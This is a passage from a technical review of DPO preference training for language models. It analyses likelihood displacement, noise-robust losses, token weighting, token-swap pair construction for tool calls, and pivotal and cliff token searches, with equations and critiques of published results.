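Adding more pairs with clear preferences may not have helped. In a separate experiment with a small neural network, accuracy with reversed correlations stayed at around 25% as the number of clear pairs rose from 2,000 to 128,000. When ties made up 25% of the data, accuracy reached about 70% with 32,000 pairs.

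These results don't contradict those of Chen and colleagues, who measured performance on the task they trained for, where favouring a correlated feature may do no harm. Their tied pairs also had one label each, based on the marginally higher score, instead of deliberately balanced labels. The hotel test is artificial, though, and doesn't show that a large model trained on ordinary conversations would improve in the same way.

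Balanced labels matter most for pairs that split at a near-tied token. Thornley and colleagues warn that a judge influenced by irrelevant features will tend to favour those features when choosing between nearly equal responses, which can make the problem worse. A developer who knows that "4" and "four" lead to equally good answers could include the pair with both labels to teach the policy to be indifferent between them. But since the answers differ in almost nothing else, the policy would learn little beyond indifference to number format.

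### When both responses become less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability, so it can decrease even when the chosen response becomes less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen response falls by 1.0 and that of the rejected response by 2.5. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.15, the same as in this report's first example, where the chosen response became more probable. Researchers call this drop in the chosen response's probability likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to other responses.

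Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. A small update along g_w − g_l changes them in proportion to

$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l) \propto g_w\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2$$

If the gradients have lengths of 1.0 and 1.1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, their inner product is 1.045. The log-probability of the chosen response then changes by −0.045 and that of the rejected response by −0.165, so both fall. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 0.45. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, so displacement is more likely in pairs that share most of their words.

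Pal and colleagues described the problem in 2024. Saini and colleagues credit them with DPO-Positive, a variant that addresses it, particularly for pairs whose responses differ by only a few edits. Also in 2024, Razin and colleagues filtered out pairs based on how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses were. Later work has mostly changed the loss. Hui Yuan and colleagues (2025) worked out how the two gradients interact and proposed rescaling them or masking some tokens. Im and colleagues (2026) regularise the combined probability of both responses, averaged over their length.

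Displacement can make arbitrary labels on near-copies harmful. If both answers to the pens question are right, labeling either one as preferred has no benefit, and the update may make both less probable. The decline has to come from other words or from the parameters that the positions share, because under the formula for Δp_a the chosen token at the split always becomes more probable.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

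Several variants of DPO assume that some labels are flipped. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that a 10% increase in the rate of flipped labels can reduce the win rate by 30%. They compare their method, FA-DPO, with two others.

Label smoothing, which Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, treats each label as wrong with probability ε and mixes the losses for both orders:

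$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the loss for the opposite order instead:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m)+\epsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

If a fraction ε of labels really are flipped at random, this loss equals the loss on clean labels on average. Both methods use one value of ε for the whole dataset, whereas FA-DPO estimates a separate value for each pair:

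$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = -\log\big[(1-\epsilon_x)\,\sigma(m)+\epsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A small logistic model predicts ε_x from the responses' lengths, log-probabilities and implicit rewards. Training alternates between this model and the policy. Xu and colleagues prove that, if the flip probabilities are accurate, the loss on corrupted data has the same minimiser as the ordinary loss on clean data.

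The table compares the weight that each loss uses in place of σ(−m) in the DPO gradient. The last column gives each loss's result for a 50:50 near-tie where 60% of repeated labels favour one token, with ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1.

| Loss | Weight in the gradient | Weight at m = 0 | Final share of favoured token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.50 | 98.3% |
| Label smoothing | σ(−m) − ε | 0.40 | 96.2% |
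| Robust DPO | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 0.625 | 99.4% |
| FA-DPO | σ(−m) × (1 − 2ε)σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε)σ(m) + ε] | 0.40 | 99.4% |

Robust DPO and FA-DPO turn the 60% into a more extreme final split than plain DPO does, because they correct for flipped labels that are assumed to hide part of a true preference. If the two tokens are equally good, there is no true preference for this correction to recover.

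Label smoothing gives a pair with only one label a finite but distant optimum. With ε = 0.1, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 2.2. If one token supplies the whole margin and β = 0.1, this requires a shift of 22 in the log-odds. To hold the near-tie in the table at 69:31, ε would need to be about 0.4, which would also weaken the accurate labels in the dataset.

FA-DPO handles these pairs better if its estimates of ε_x are good, because it gives a pair with ε_x = 0.5 zero weight. It also reduces the weight of a label that the policy strongly contradicts. At a margin of −4 with ε_x = 0.1, the weight is about 0.12, compared with 0.98 in plain DPO. But dropping a tied pair lets its margin drift, as happened in Chen and colleagues' models trained only on clear pairs. Balanced labels or a loss for ties would pull the margin back to zero.

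### Giving shared words less weight

A further group of methods keeps the label but changes how much each token contributes. Li and colleagues compare the embedding of each token, the vector that represents it at the model's input, with those of all tokens in the other response. The highest similarity, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, gives the token a score S. Two thresholds, a and b, with a above b, then determine its weight:

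$$w = \begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & S>a\\ 1 & b\le S\le a\\ 1+S & S<b\end{cases}$$

A small network learns the thresholds during training. (The printed formula for S rescales the similarities separately for each token, which would give every token a score of 1. The accompanying description suggests that the scaling covers all comparisons between the two responses.)

They compared this method, AAO, with DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a model judges the answers:

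| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, AAO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, AAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 22.5% | 28.4% | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 45.9% | 48.1% | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 20.5% | 25.0% | 8.1% | 13.6% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6% | 36.7% | 17.0% | 24.2% |

Random weights gave lower AlpacaEval results than plain DPO for all four models, so the choice of weights matters. However, AAO also adds a loss that directly raises the probability of the chosen response. This loss could reduce likelihood displacement by itself, so the comparison with DPO does not isolate the effect of the weights.

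The score also ignores word order. If one response computes "5 − 3" and the other "3 − 5", every token has an exact match in the other response and gets a weight near zero, although the order determines which answer is right.

Saini and colleagues use a simpler rule. They count the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and give zero weight to any token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the total. This masks about 50 types, mostly common words, punctuation and formatting marks. For Llama 3's vocabulary, these account for 36% of the tokens in held-out responses and 47% of the tokens that chosen and rejected responses share. The words stay in the text as context but drop out of the margin:

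$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t w(y_{w,t})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})} - \sum_t w(y_{l,t})\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})}\right]$$

with w equal to 0 for masked types and 1 for the rest.

To check that frequent tokens carry little information about quality, they had a reward model rank edited responses. Its rankings agreed with human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance, when only the frequent tokens were left, and 61.4% of the time when those tokens were removed. Agreement was 56.7% after deleting the same number of random tokens and 67.8% for complete responses. Masking also made the gradients of chosen and rejected responses less similar at every checkpoint they measured.

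Each training pair consisted of the best and worst of five on-policy samples for a prompt. On AlpacaEval 2, masking raised the win rate from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B. The benefit depended heavily on how many token types were masked. Llama's win rate was 48.2% with about 25 types masked and 42.7% with about 100, both below plain DPO. Because only one of the three settings helped, the improvement could partly reflect tuning to the benchmark. Masking 50 random types left the win rate at 50.2%, but random types are mostly rare, so this control changed far fewer positions.

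A frequency mask can also remove the token that decided the outcome. One of Saini and colleagues' lists for Llama 3's vocabulary includes the digits 1 to 4. In a pair that splits at "4" and "six", masking the tokens on that list would remove the direct contribution of "4" but keep that of "six", even though the choice between them determines whether the pens cost £8 or £12.

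## Does perturbing near-tied tokens produce better pairs?

Developers can build pairs by swapping a near-tied token into a response and scoring the result, instead of changing the loss. The main test used tool calls, which a program can check, and the trained model improved a good deal. But the experiments don't show how much of the improvement came from the swaps, and nobody measured whether the labels became more accurate.

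### Swapping tokens in tool calls

A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a function and gives values for its parameters, so that a program can run it. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TTPA* (Token-level Tool-use Preference Alignment) that near-ties are especially harmful in tool calls. When the most probable tokens have similar probabilities, the choice between them depends on chance and the decoding method, and a single wrong token can make the whole call fail. They also criticise the usual way of building preference pairs for tool use, in which a person or a judge model compares complete sequences of calls. They think these comparisons miss small errors inside a call and produce noisy pairs.

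Their method works on one call at a time. As the policy writes the call, the method looks for high-ranked tokens that are almost as probable as the leading one, and sometimes uses one of them instead. The token of rank j qualifies if

$$p_1 - p_j < \epsilon$$

where p₁ is the probability of the leading token and ε is a fixed threshold. The method changes only a few tokens at a time, and the number of calls it samples depends on the probabilities. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the policy rewrites the rest of the call after a swap. It probably does, because in one of their examples "New York" replaces the whole of "Malaga, Spain".

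Neither the published paper nor the Huang and colleagues preprint gives a value for ε, although the method depends on it. Since the runner-up can have at most the probability that the leader leaves over, a swap is possible only where

$$p_1 < \frac{1+\epsilon}{2}$$

With ε = 0.05, a token can be swapped only where the leading token has a probability below 52.5%. With ε = 0.5, the limit rises to 75%, and many of the swaps would no longer involve near-ties. A large ε is also a problem where the policy is very uncertain, because every token in the vocabulary qualifies once p₁ is below ε. Huang and colleagues restrict the candidates to the top-ranked tokens, which should exclude absurd ones, but they don't say how many they keep. Like any rule based on the gap, theirs selects different positions than an entropy threshold would.

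### Where the tasks come from

Huang and colleagues built tasks with known solutions by writing the question last. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini generated a scenario, made a series of tool calls, wrote an answer from the results, and finally wrote the question that a user might have asked. Every question therefore comes with calls that solve it, and the scorer can compare the policy's calls with these references.

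This produced 3,895 tasks, which use 114 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another) and need 5.56 calls each on average. Huang and colleagues built 8,550 preference pairs from these tasks. If they used all the tasks, that is about 0.4 pairs per call, so at least 60% of the calls produced no pair. Near-ties that lead to a worse call may therefore be fairly rare at the ε they used, which is unknown.

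### Scoring five versions of one call

The scorer checks for six kinds of error. A call that a program can't parse gets zero. Any other call earns 3 points for the right tool name, 3 for including the required parameters, 1 for using valid parameter names, 2 for the right value types and 2 for the right values. The scorer averages the type and value checks over all the parameters. The maximum is 11 points, and the published example suggests that Huang and colleagues divide the score by this total. They chose the weights based on preliminary observations.

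In the example, a user planning a holiday in Malaga wants the top five hotels, sorted from the lowest price. The policy first has to look up the city's ID number with the tool "search_hotel_location", and a second tool then uses that number to find hotels. The table compares the published scores for five versions of the first call with the scores that the weights imply.

| Sampled call | Error | Score from the weights | Published score |
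|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up "Malaga, Spain" | None | 11/11 = 1 | 1 |
| Looks up "New York" | Wrong value | 9/11 = 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Names the parameter "questions" instead of "question" | Wrong parameter name | 3/11 = 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Calls "search_hotel" | Wrong tool name | 8/11 = 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Leaves out a closing brace | Invalid format | 0 | 0 |

The score for the misnamed parameter makes sense if the scorer can't match it to the reference, so that the call also loses the points for type and value. The other two imperfect scores above zero don't match the weights. The 0.18 is 2/11, which would follow if a wrong tool name also cancelled most of the credit for the parameters. The 0.9 is closest to 10/11, a loss of 1 point, but a wrong value should lose 2 points.

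The call for New York is also a strange example of a near-tie, because with ε = 0.05 the policy would have to give the first token of "Malaga" a probability below 52.5% even though the user had just named the city. Huang and colleagues may have used a much larger ε or written the example as an illustration.

They then pair the highest-scoring of the five calls, as the chosen response, with each of the other four. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) pairs responses the same way to teach a model which solution strategy to pick. It leaves out pairs of two weaker strategies because part of the training would then go to ranking options the model should avoid anyway.

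The discrepancies in the scores have no effect in this example, since DPO uses only the order of the two responses in a pair, and the correct call ranks first with or without the discrepancies. They would matter if none of the sampled calls were correct. Without the first call, the search for New York would become the chosen response, and DPO would make it more probable. Huang and colleagues don't mention a minimum score that would prevent this. The New York search may even be the worst of the four errors for the user, because it returns a plausible list of hotels, whereas a missing brace causes a visible failure and the policy can try again.

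### Can a program's labels be arbitrary too?

Huang and colleagues point out that one of the benchmarks they use, the Berkeley Function-Calling benchmark (BFCL), marks some correct calls as wrong. In one question, the user asks for the closest Tesco stores to Letterkenny in Ireland. The benchmark accepts only the default search radius of 10 miles and the default limit of five stores, so it marked their model's call, which used a radius of 5 and a limit of 3, as wrong. On a set of 400 questions, they concluded that 9 of the 18 calls marked as failures were correct.

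The Tesco verdict is debatable, because a smaller radius could miss a store. The paper's training labels could have the same problem, because its scorer also compares each value with a single reference call. The diagram of the scorer shows a simple test for equality, although elsewhere the paper describes value errors as significant deviations from the reference, without defining "significant". If the reference is "Malaga, Spain" and the policy writes "Malaga", the tool may well return the same city for both. Under a strict comparison, the policy's call would still be the rejected response, and the label on that pair would be arbitrary.

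Huang and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens or measure the noise in labels from judge models and people, which they criticise. They therefore haven't tested their claim that the method produces less noisy pairs, though it is plausible because a program reliably catches missing braces.

### Results on tool use

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the full method and tested it on two parts of ToolBench, which measures how often a model picks suitable tools and fills in their parameters within a limited number of steps. They also tested it on BFCL, which checks the tool calls themselves, and on 385 of their own generated tasks. The table averages the variants of each test.

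| Test | Qwen2.5 7B before training | After TTPA | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, I1-instruction | 46.3% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| ToolBench, I1-tool | 51.5% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| BFCL, several tools available | 83.3% | 82.4% | 83.2% |
| BFCL, one tool available | 84.2% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| BFCL, relevance | 77.8% | 94.5% | 77.8% |
| Their own tasks | 43.3% | 71.1% | 59.3% |

The gains on ToolBench are large, but those on BFCL are mostly small, and the model did slightly worse when several tools were available. The relevance test checks whether the model makes a call when a suitable tool is available. Every relevance score in the paper is a multiple of 1/18, within rounding, so the test probably has only 18 questions. The rise from 77.8% to 94.5% would then come from three more correct answers.

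None of these figures isolates the effect of the swaps. Huang and colleagues describe the GPT-4o tasks as both supervised fine-tuning data and the source of the pairs, so much of the improvement could come from imitating GPT-4o's calls. Their own test tasks also favour the trained model because they share a generator and scorer with the training data.

### With and without the swaps

The published paper's appendix includes an experiment that is not in the preprint. Huang and colleagues call it preliminary. They trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without token-level sampling, and tested both versions on BFCL, which includes live questions from real use.

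| BFCL test | With token-level sampling | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Several tools, live | 60.5% | 54.7% |
| One tool, live | 68.2% | 66.6% |
| Several tools | 84% | 78% |
| One tool | 85.5% | 79% |
| Relevance, live | 88.8% | 94.4% |

Token-level sampling improved the first four results by 5.0 points on average. On the 400 questions with one tool, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain it. The difference could still partly reflect variation between training runs, because the paper gives one result per version. The drop in relevance probably comes from a single question, with 16 of 18 correct instead of 17.

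This experiment is the closest to a direct test of perturbing near-tied tokens, but Huang and colleagues don't describe what replaced the sampling in the second version. If that version had no preference training, the experiment shows only that DPO on these pairs is better than no DPO. If it used pairs of ordinary samples, the experiment would support the swaps themselves, provided that both versions had the same scorer and the same number of pairs. Swapping tokens at random positions would be a useful further control, since the policy might learn something from any single error in a tool call.

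### Does training remove the near-ties?

Huang and colleagues also measured how many calls their sampling rule produced per turn, before and after training. They argue that the ideal is one, because the policy would then make the right call without considering alternatives. For the 7B model, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.80, while the maximum fell from 1.99 to 1.62 and the variance from 0.13 to 0.08. They take this as a sign that training makes token-level errors less likely.

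The averages are hard to interpret. A ratio below one means that some turns produced no call, so the increase could come from fewer empty turns or from more alternatives. The lower maximum and variance suggest that the policy has fewer near-ties, but that doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, because DPO can turn a near-tie into a near-certainty whether or not the labels are right. The benchmark scores are better evidence of accuracy.

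The Malaga example is unusual in having five calls. Even in the most uncertain case, the rule produced an average of only 1.99 calls per turn.

### What a swap adds to ordinary sampling

At a true near-tie, ordinary sampling usually finds both tokens anyway. Take the earlier example of a policy that gives "current_weather" a probability of 0.49 and "weather_forecast" 0.47. The chance that five ordinary samples contain at least one call to each is

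$$1 - 0.51^5 - 0.53^5 \approx 0.92$$

If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.03, the chance would be only 14%, and a forced swap would save many samples. But a rule with a small ε never makes that swap. It forces an alternative only where the policy would soon have sampled one anyway.

*Branching Policy Optimization* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for agents that use tools, still gives a reason to concentrate on uncertain positions. Where the policy is already confident, new samples are mostly near-duplicates and waste the sampling budget. This applies to ordinary sampling, but a forced swap would produce a different token even at a confident position. The stronger objection to swapping there is that the policy seldom makes the errors such a swap would introduce.

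Swaps may be more useful for controlling what differs between two calls. Suppose a call contains three independent near-ties, each split 50:50. Two ordinary samples differ at exactly one of them 37.5% of the time and at two or three of them half the time. With a single-token swap, the preference label covers fewer differences, as long as the rest of the call stays much the same.

The position of the swap also affects what DPO learns. In the pair with the missing brace, the two calls differ only at the end, so almost the whole update concerns the brace. In the pair with "question" and "questions", the same text follows the difference in both calls. Training on such near-copies risks likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less probable. Huang and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

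Developers can also isolate a decision without interfering with decoding. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes pairs for an agent that fills in web forms. A checker passes or fails every step, and the developer looks for two attempts that reached the same page and then took different actions. In one case, the goal specified a high priority, so selecting "High" is the chosen response and selecting "Low" is the rejected one. Both actions are ordinary outputs of the agent, but the method needs two attempts to reach the same page, which becomes less likely as a task gets longer.

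Whether a formatting token is worth swapping depends on the task. *TreeAdv* (2026), another reinforcement learning method, samples alternative continuations at high-entropy tokens but skips a list of tokens, including spaces, brackets and braces, whose alternatives seldom differ in meaning. Skipping them is reasonable for written mathematics, but in a tool call a missing brace is one of the errors that Huang and colleagues most want to catch.

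Most of the pairs could also come from a few uncertain passages. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that ranking positions by entropy alone can assign most of the samples to a few responses or to neighbouring positions, and it balances its sampling budget to avoid this. Huang and colleagues describe no comparable limit, so a few unfamiliar tools could supply a large share of their 8,550 pairs.

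### Raising the temperature instead

A less selective way to produce errors is to raise the temperature partway through a response. In *Step-Controlled DPO*, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this for mathematics. They started from a solution with the right final answer, kept it up to a random step, and had the model rewrite the rest at a higher temperature. They repeated this until the new version reached a wrong answer. The original solution became the chosen response and the new version became the rejected one.

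The temperature started at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. When Lu and colleagues started with a high temperature, errors accumulated and the model could produce garbled text, which gives little information about mistakes in reasoning.

Raising the temperature, like lowering it, hardly affects the choice between nearly tied tokens. It has more effect where the policy gives one token a much higher probability than the others. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the less probable one is chosen in 3.1% of draws between them at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 1.4. Step-Controlled DPO therefore adds errors mostly where Huang and colleagues' rule would leave the text unchanged, unless their ε is very large.

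Lu and colleagues checked a random sample of 87 chosen solutions with correct final answers and found errors in only 2 of the 369 steps. They mixed the new pairs with ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions. The table shows the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. One baseline uses extra ordinary pairs to match the amount of data.

| Model | DPO | DPO, same amount of data | Step-Controlled DPO |
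|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, their own fine-tuning | 78.8% / 45.1% | 79.0% / 45.7% | 80.1% / 47.7% |
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 81.0% / 28.7% | 81.4% / 29.0% | 81.7% / 29.3% |
| MathCoder-Mistral 7B | 79.2% / 42.9% | 78.3% / 41.1% | 80.4% / 43.3% |
| InternLM2 20B | 87.0% / 57.6% | 88.2% / 57.5% | 88.5% / 58.1% |

Each cell gives GSM8K first and MATH second. Step-Controlled DPO did better than the baseline with equal data in all eight comparisons, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. This is a fairer test than the one in *TTPA*, because the baseline is clear and the amounts of data match. Some gains are very small, though. On GSM8K, 0.3 points is about four of the 1,319 test problems. For MathCoder, the extra ordinary pairs lowered the baseline's scores, and Step-Controlled DPO beat the smaller DPO run by only 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.4 on MATH.

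Lu and colleagues attribute the improvement to more precise supervision, because the loss covers only the steps after the restart. But leaving out the earlier steps doesn't change the loss, since the terms for shared opening steps cancel in DPO. Any benefit must come from using pairs that share correct early steps and differ later. Even in these pairs, the first step after the restart may be correct, and the error may appear only later.

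The main comparisons don't separate the effect of the shared opening from that of the raised temperature. Restarting solutions at temperature 1 would separate them, though it would need more samples to find wrong answers. The rejected response in these pairs also always comes from the higher temperature, so DPO can reduce the loss by making unusual wording less probable, even when that wording is unrelated to the error. The ordinary pairs in the mix should limit this effect. Huang and colleagues' method avoids it to some extent because the scorer compares all the sampled calls, and a call with a swapped token can be chosen as the preferred response.

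### Many rejected responses for one prompt

Perturbation makes it easy to produce several bad versions of the same response, but more pairs don't necessarily help. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue Shakespeare's sonnets, using the first three lines as the prompt. Shakespeare's own continuation was the chosen response, and the model generated the rejected ones. They scored the results with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a text shares with the original.

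| Pairs | Prompts | Rejected responses per prompt | Change in chrF from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 97, all from sonnets used in fine-tuning | 1 | +0.19 |
| 65 | 65, from other sonnets | 1 | +0.28 |
| 325 | The same 65 | 5 | 0 |

With five rejected responses per prompt, no epoch of DPO improved on the fine-tuned model. Feng and Yang suggest that training on slight variations of the same few prompts reinforced them too strongly and became unstable. However, the differences are small. Before DPO, the fine-tuned model's scores at the same temperature had a standard deviation of 0.28 between random seeds, as large as the best gain in the table. The development set also had only 12 poems.

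When Feng and Yang changed the number of rejected responses per prompt, they also changed how they chose them. With one, they used the lowest-scoring continuation that passed their filter. With five, they used what they call the top five, which may have been closer to the original and therefore harder to learn from. The DPO loss printed in the paper also leaves out the reference model, so it has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point.

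Huang and colleagues' data are much more varied, with thousands of tasks and about 2.2 pairs for each, and their rejected calls usually contain a definite error. But the best call is paired with all the others, so every pair from a turn has the same chosen call. If the scorer picks the wrong call, because the reference was too strict or no sampled call was correct, all of those pairs reinforce that mistake.

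## Which uncertain tokens are worth building a pair on?

A small gap between the top two token probabilities means that sampling could easily pick either token, but it doesn't show whether the choice affects the model's success. To find out, a developer can generate many rollouts from each token, check the answers and compare the success rates. A pair is worth building if the rates differ a lot. This test takes much more compute than reading the gap off the next-token distribution.

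### Pivotal token search

In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a method of this kind, which they used to train a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model. They call a token pivotal if it changes the probability of success by more than a threshold, and they find such tokens with a recursive search.

In the wrong answer "Twelve pens make six groups of two, so they cost £12", the success probability might be 0.70 at the start, 0.05 after "Twelve pens make six groups" and 0 at the end. With a threshold of 0.2, the search skips the part from "of two" onwards, where the probability changes by only 0.05. The probability falls by 0.65 over the first five words, so the search splits them and estimates the success probability at the new boundary. It keeps splitting any segment with a large change until only one token is left, here "six".

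The preference pair then has an unusual form, with a single token for each response. The prompt is the question plus "Twelve pens make", the chosen response is "4", and the rejected response is "six". The search has already generated both tokens in its rollouts. The DPO margin contains only these two log-probabilities, so training doesn't reward or penalize any later words. The label is also based on many rollouts, so chance affects it less than it would a label from one continuation per token.

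Abdin and colleagues applied the search to mathematics, coding and question answering, where a program can check the result. They used only questions with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, because pivotal tokens are rare when a question is very easy or very hard. The search can miss a token that lowers the success probability if a later rise in the same segment cancels the drop, so it finds every pivotal token only if the probability moves mostly in one direction.

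A mathematics solution from GPT-4o shows that tokens that affect correctness need not be near-tied. The word "negative" greatly improved the chance of a correct answer, although its probability was 0.31 and that of the leading token, "product", was 0.66. A later token put the solution at risk again, with a probability of 0.12 against 0.88 for the leading token. The gaps are 0.35 and 0.76, so a rule that looks for gaps below 0.05 would miss both positions. In an ordinary preference pair, using the full solution as the chosen response would reinforce the risky token along with the helpful one, as Abdin and colleagues point out.

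A pivotal token doesn't have to be a mistake. In another example, the model could clear the fractions in an equation by cross-multiplying or by multiplying both sides by each denominator. Both methods are valid, but the model reached the right answer more often by cross-multiplying.

The search supplied most of the roughly 250,000 pairs used in the first round of DPO. The second round used about 850,000 full-length pairs that GPT-4o had judged. The table compares the model after supervised fine-tuning with the models produced by adding either round alone or both.

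| Benchmark | Fine-tuning only | Pivotal pairs | Judged pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 79.5 | 81.6 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| Arena-Hard | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |

Pivotal pairs helped more with mathematics, and judged pairs more on Arena-Hard, where a GPT-4 judge also scores the answers. But the two sets differ in their prompts, scorer and the models that wrote the responses. A fairer test of single-token pairs would compare them with full-length pairs from the same questions, labelled by the same checker.

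### How probability limits a token's effect

The success probability before a token is the average of the success probabilities after every possible token, weighted by how often the model samples each one. Suppose there are only two tokens. The worse one has probability q and leads to success with probability v, and the better one leads to success with probability u. Then

$$\text{success before} = qv + (1-q)u, \qquad \text{fall after the worse token} = (1-q)(u-v)$$

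and sampling the better token raises the success probability by q(u − v). The table uses u = 0.9 and v = 0.4.

| Probability of the worse token | Success before | Fall after the worse token | Rise after the better token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.885 | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.97 | 0.415 | 0.015 | 0.485 |

For the same difference in quality between two tokens, sampling the worse one causes a large fall in expected quality if it was improbable, and almost none if the model nearly always picks it. Searching for large falls will therefore favour rare bad samples over the model's habitual mistakes.

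The last column also gives the gain from always choosing the better token at that position. Correcting a mistake that the model makes 3% of the time gains 0.015, and correcting an even split gains 0.25. The gain is largest where the model usually chooses the worse token, but a single DPO update barely changes that choice. If an update raises the better token's logit by a small amount δ and lowers the other's by δ, the success probability rises by 0.25δ at the even split and by about 0.03δ in the first and last rows. For a given difference between u and v, one update helps most at a near-tie, though it does not help at all if u and v are equal.

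### Cliff tokens

*Cliff Tokens* looks only for drops in success probability, but checks every position instead of using binary search. It tests seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model wrote one response to each of 100 problems from GSM1K (school mathematics), 100 from MATH500 (competition mathematics) and 30 from AIME 2025 (a harder competition). The researchers estimated the success probability after each token from 64 rollouts, stopping early if the estimate stayed at zero for 20 tokens in a row. This took 4,047 hours on A100 GPUs.

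With 64 rollouts, the estimates fluctuate even when nothing has changed. The study therefore counts a token as a cliff only if the estimated success probability falls from p₁ to p₂ by more than a threshold that allows for this noise:

$$p_1-p_2 \;>\; 0.1 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{64}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.645 comes from a one-sided test at the 95% level. The right-hand side ranges from 0.18 to 0.24. Estimates near 0.5 are noisier, so a fall from 0.20 to 0 counts as a cliff but a fall from 0.60 to 0.40 does not. The test found 709 cliff tokens in 1,610 responses.

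To check that cliffs cause failures, the researchers took wrong responses with at least one cliff and generated new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, 60% of continuations from before the token were right, compared with 23% from after it. For Llama 3.2 3B on MATH500, it was 47% compared with 15%. So a single token often made a right answer much less likely, but seldom ruled it out. About a third of all responses with a cliff still ended with the right answer.

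Other models showed much smaller differences. The figures were 48% and 39% for Gemma 3 4B on MATH500, and 38% and 36% for Qwen3-4B on GSM1K, although the Qwen comparison covers only four responses. Every cliff had shown a fall of at least 18 percentage points in the original rollouts. If all those falls were real, the new rollouts should show a similar average fall. They show a smaller one, so some of the cliffs must be false alarms.

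### Three kinds of cliff

The study sorts cliffs by token entropy and by whether the model sampled its most probable token. A deterministic cliff is the most probable token at a position with entropy below 0.056. An uncertain cliff is the most probable token at a position with higher entropy. A sampled-off cliff is a token other than the most probable one, sampled at a position with entropy above the threshold.

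An entropy of 0.056 corresponds to a leading token with a probability of about 0.99, so "uncertain" covers far more than near-ties. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, for example, would qualify. Uncertain cliffs had an average probability between 56% and 63% in the three models for which *Cliff Tokens* gives a figure. Some were probably near-ties, but the study does not measure the gap between the top two tokens. Sampled-off cliffs averaged 20% to 29%, and many must have had a much more probable competitor.

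Deterministic cliffs, where the success probability appears to drop sharply at a token the model samples at least 99% of the time, are almost certainly false alarms. At least 99% of the rollouts from just before such a token will include it, so the success probability can fall by at most one percentage point, far less than the 18 points the test requires. The study's sampling settings, with temperatures of 1.0 or lower and some unlikely tokens removed, only strengthen this argument. A real fall of that size would be possible only if the software generated the rollouts differently from the original response. The model does make confident mistakes, but the success probability has already fallen before it writes them, so this test can't find them.

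False alarms should occur on all kinds of token. If they are equally likely on each kind, we can roughly estimate the fraction of cliffs that are false by dividing the fraction of cliffs that fall on deterministic tokens by the fraction of all tokens that are deterministic.

| Model | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off | Deterministic share of all tokens | Estimated false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
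| Qwen3-8B | 47.9% | 34.4% | 17.7% | 69.1% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.4% | 36.1% | 19.4% | 73.9% | 60% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 29.8% | 41.9% | 28.2% | 64.3% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 52.8% | 66.8% | 33% |
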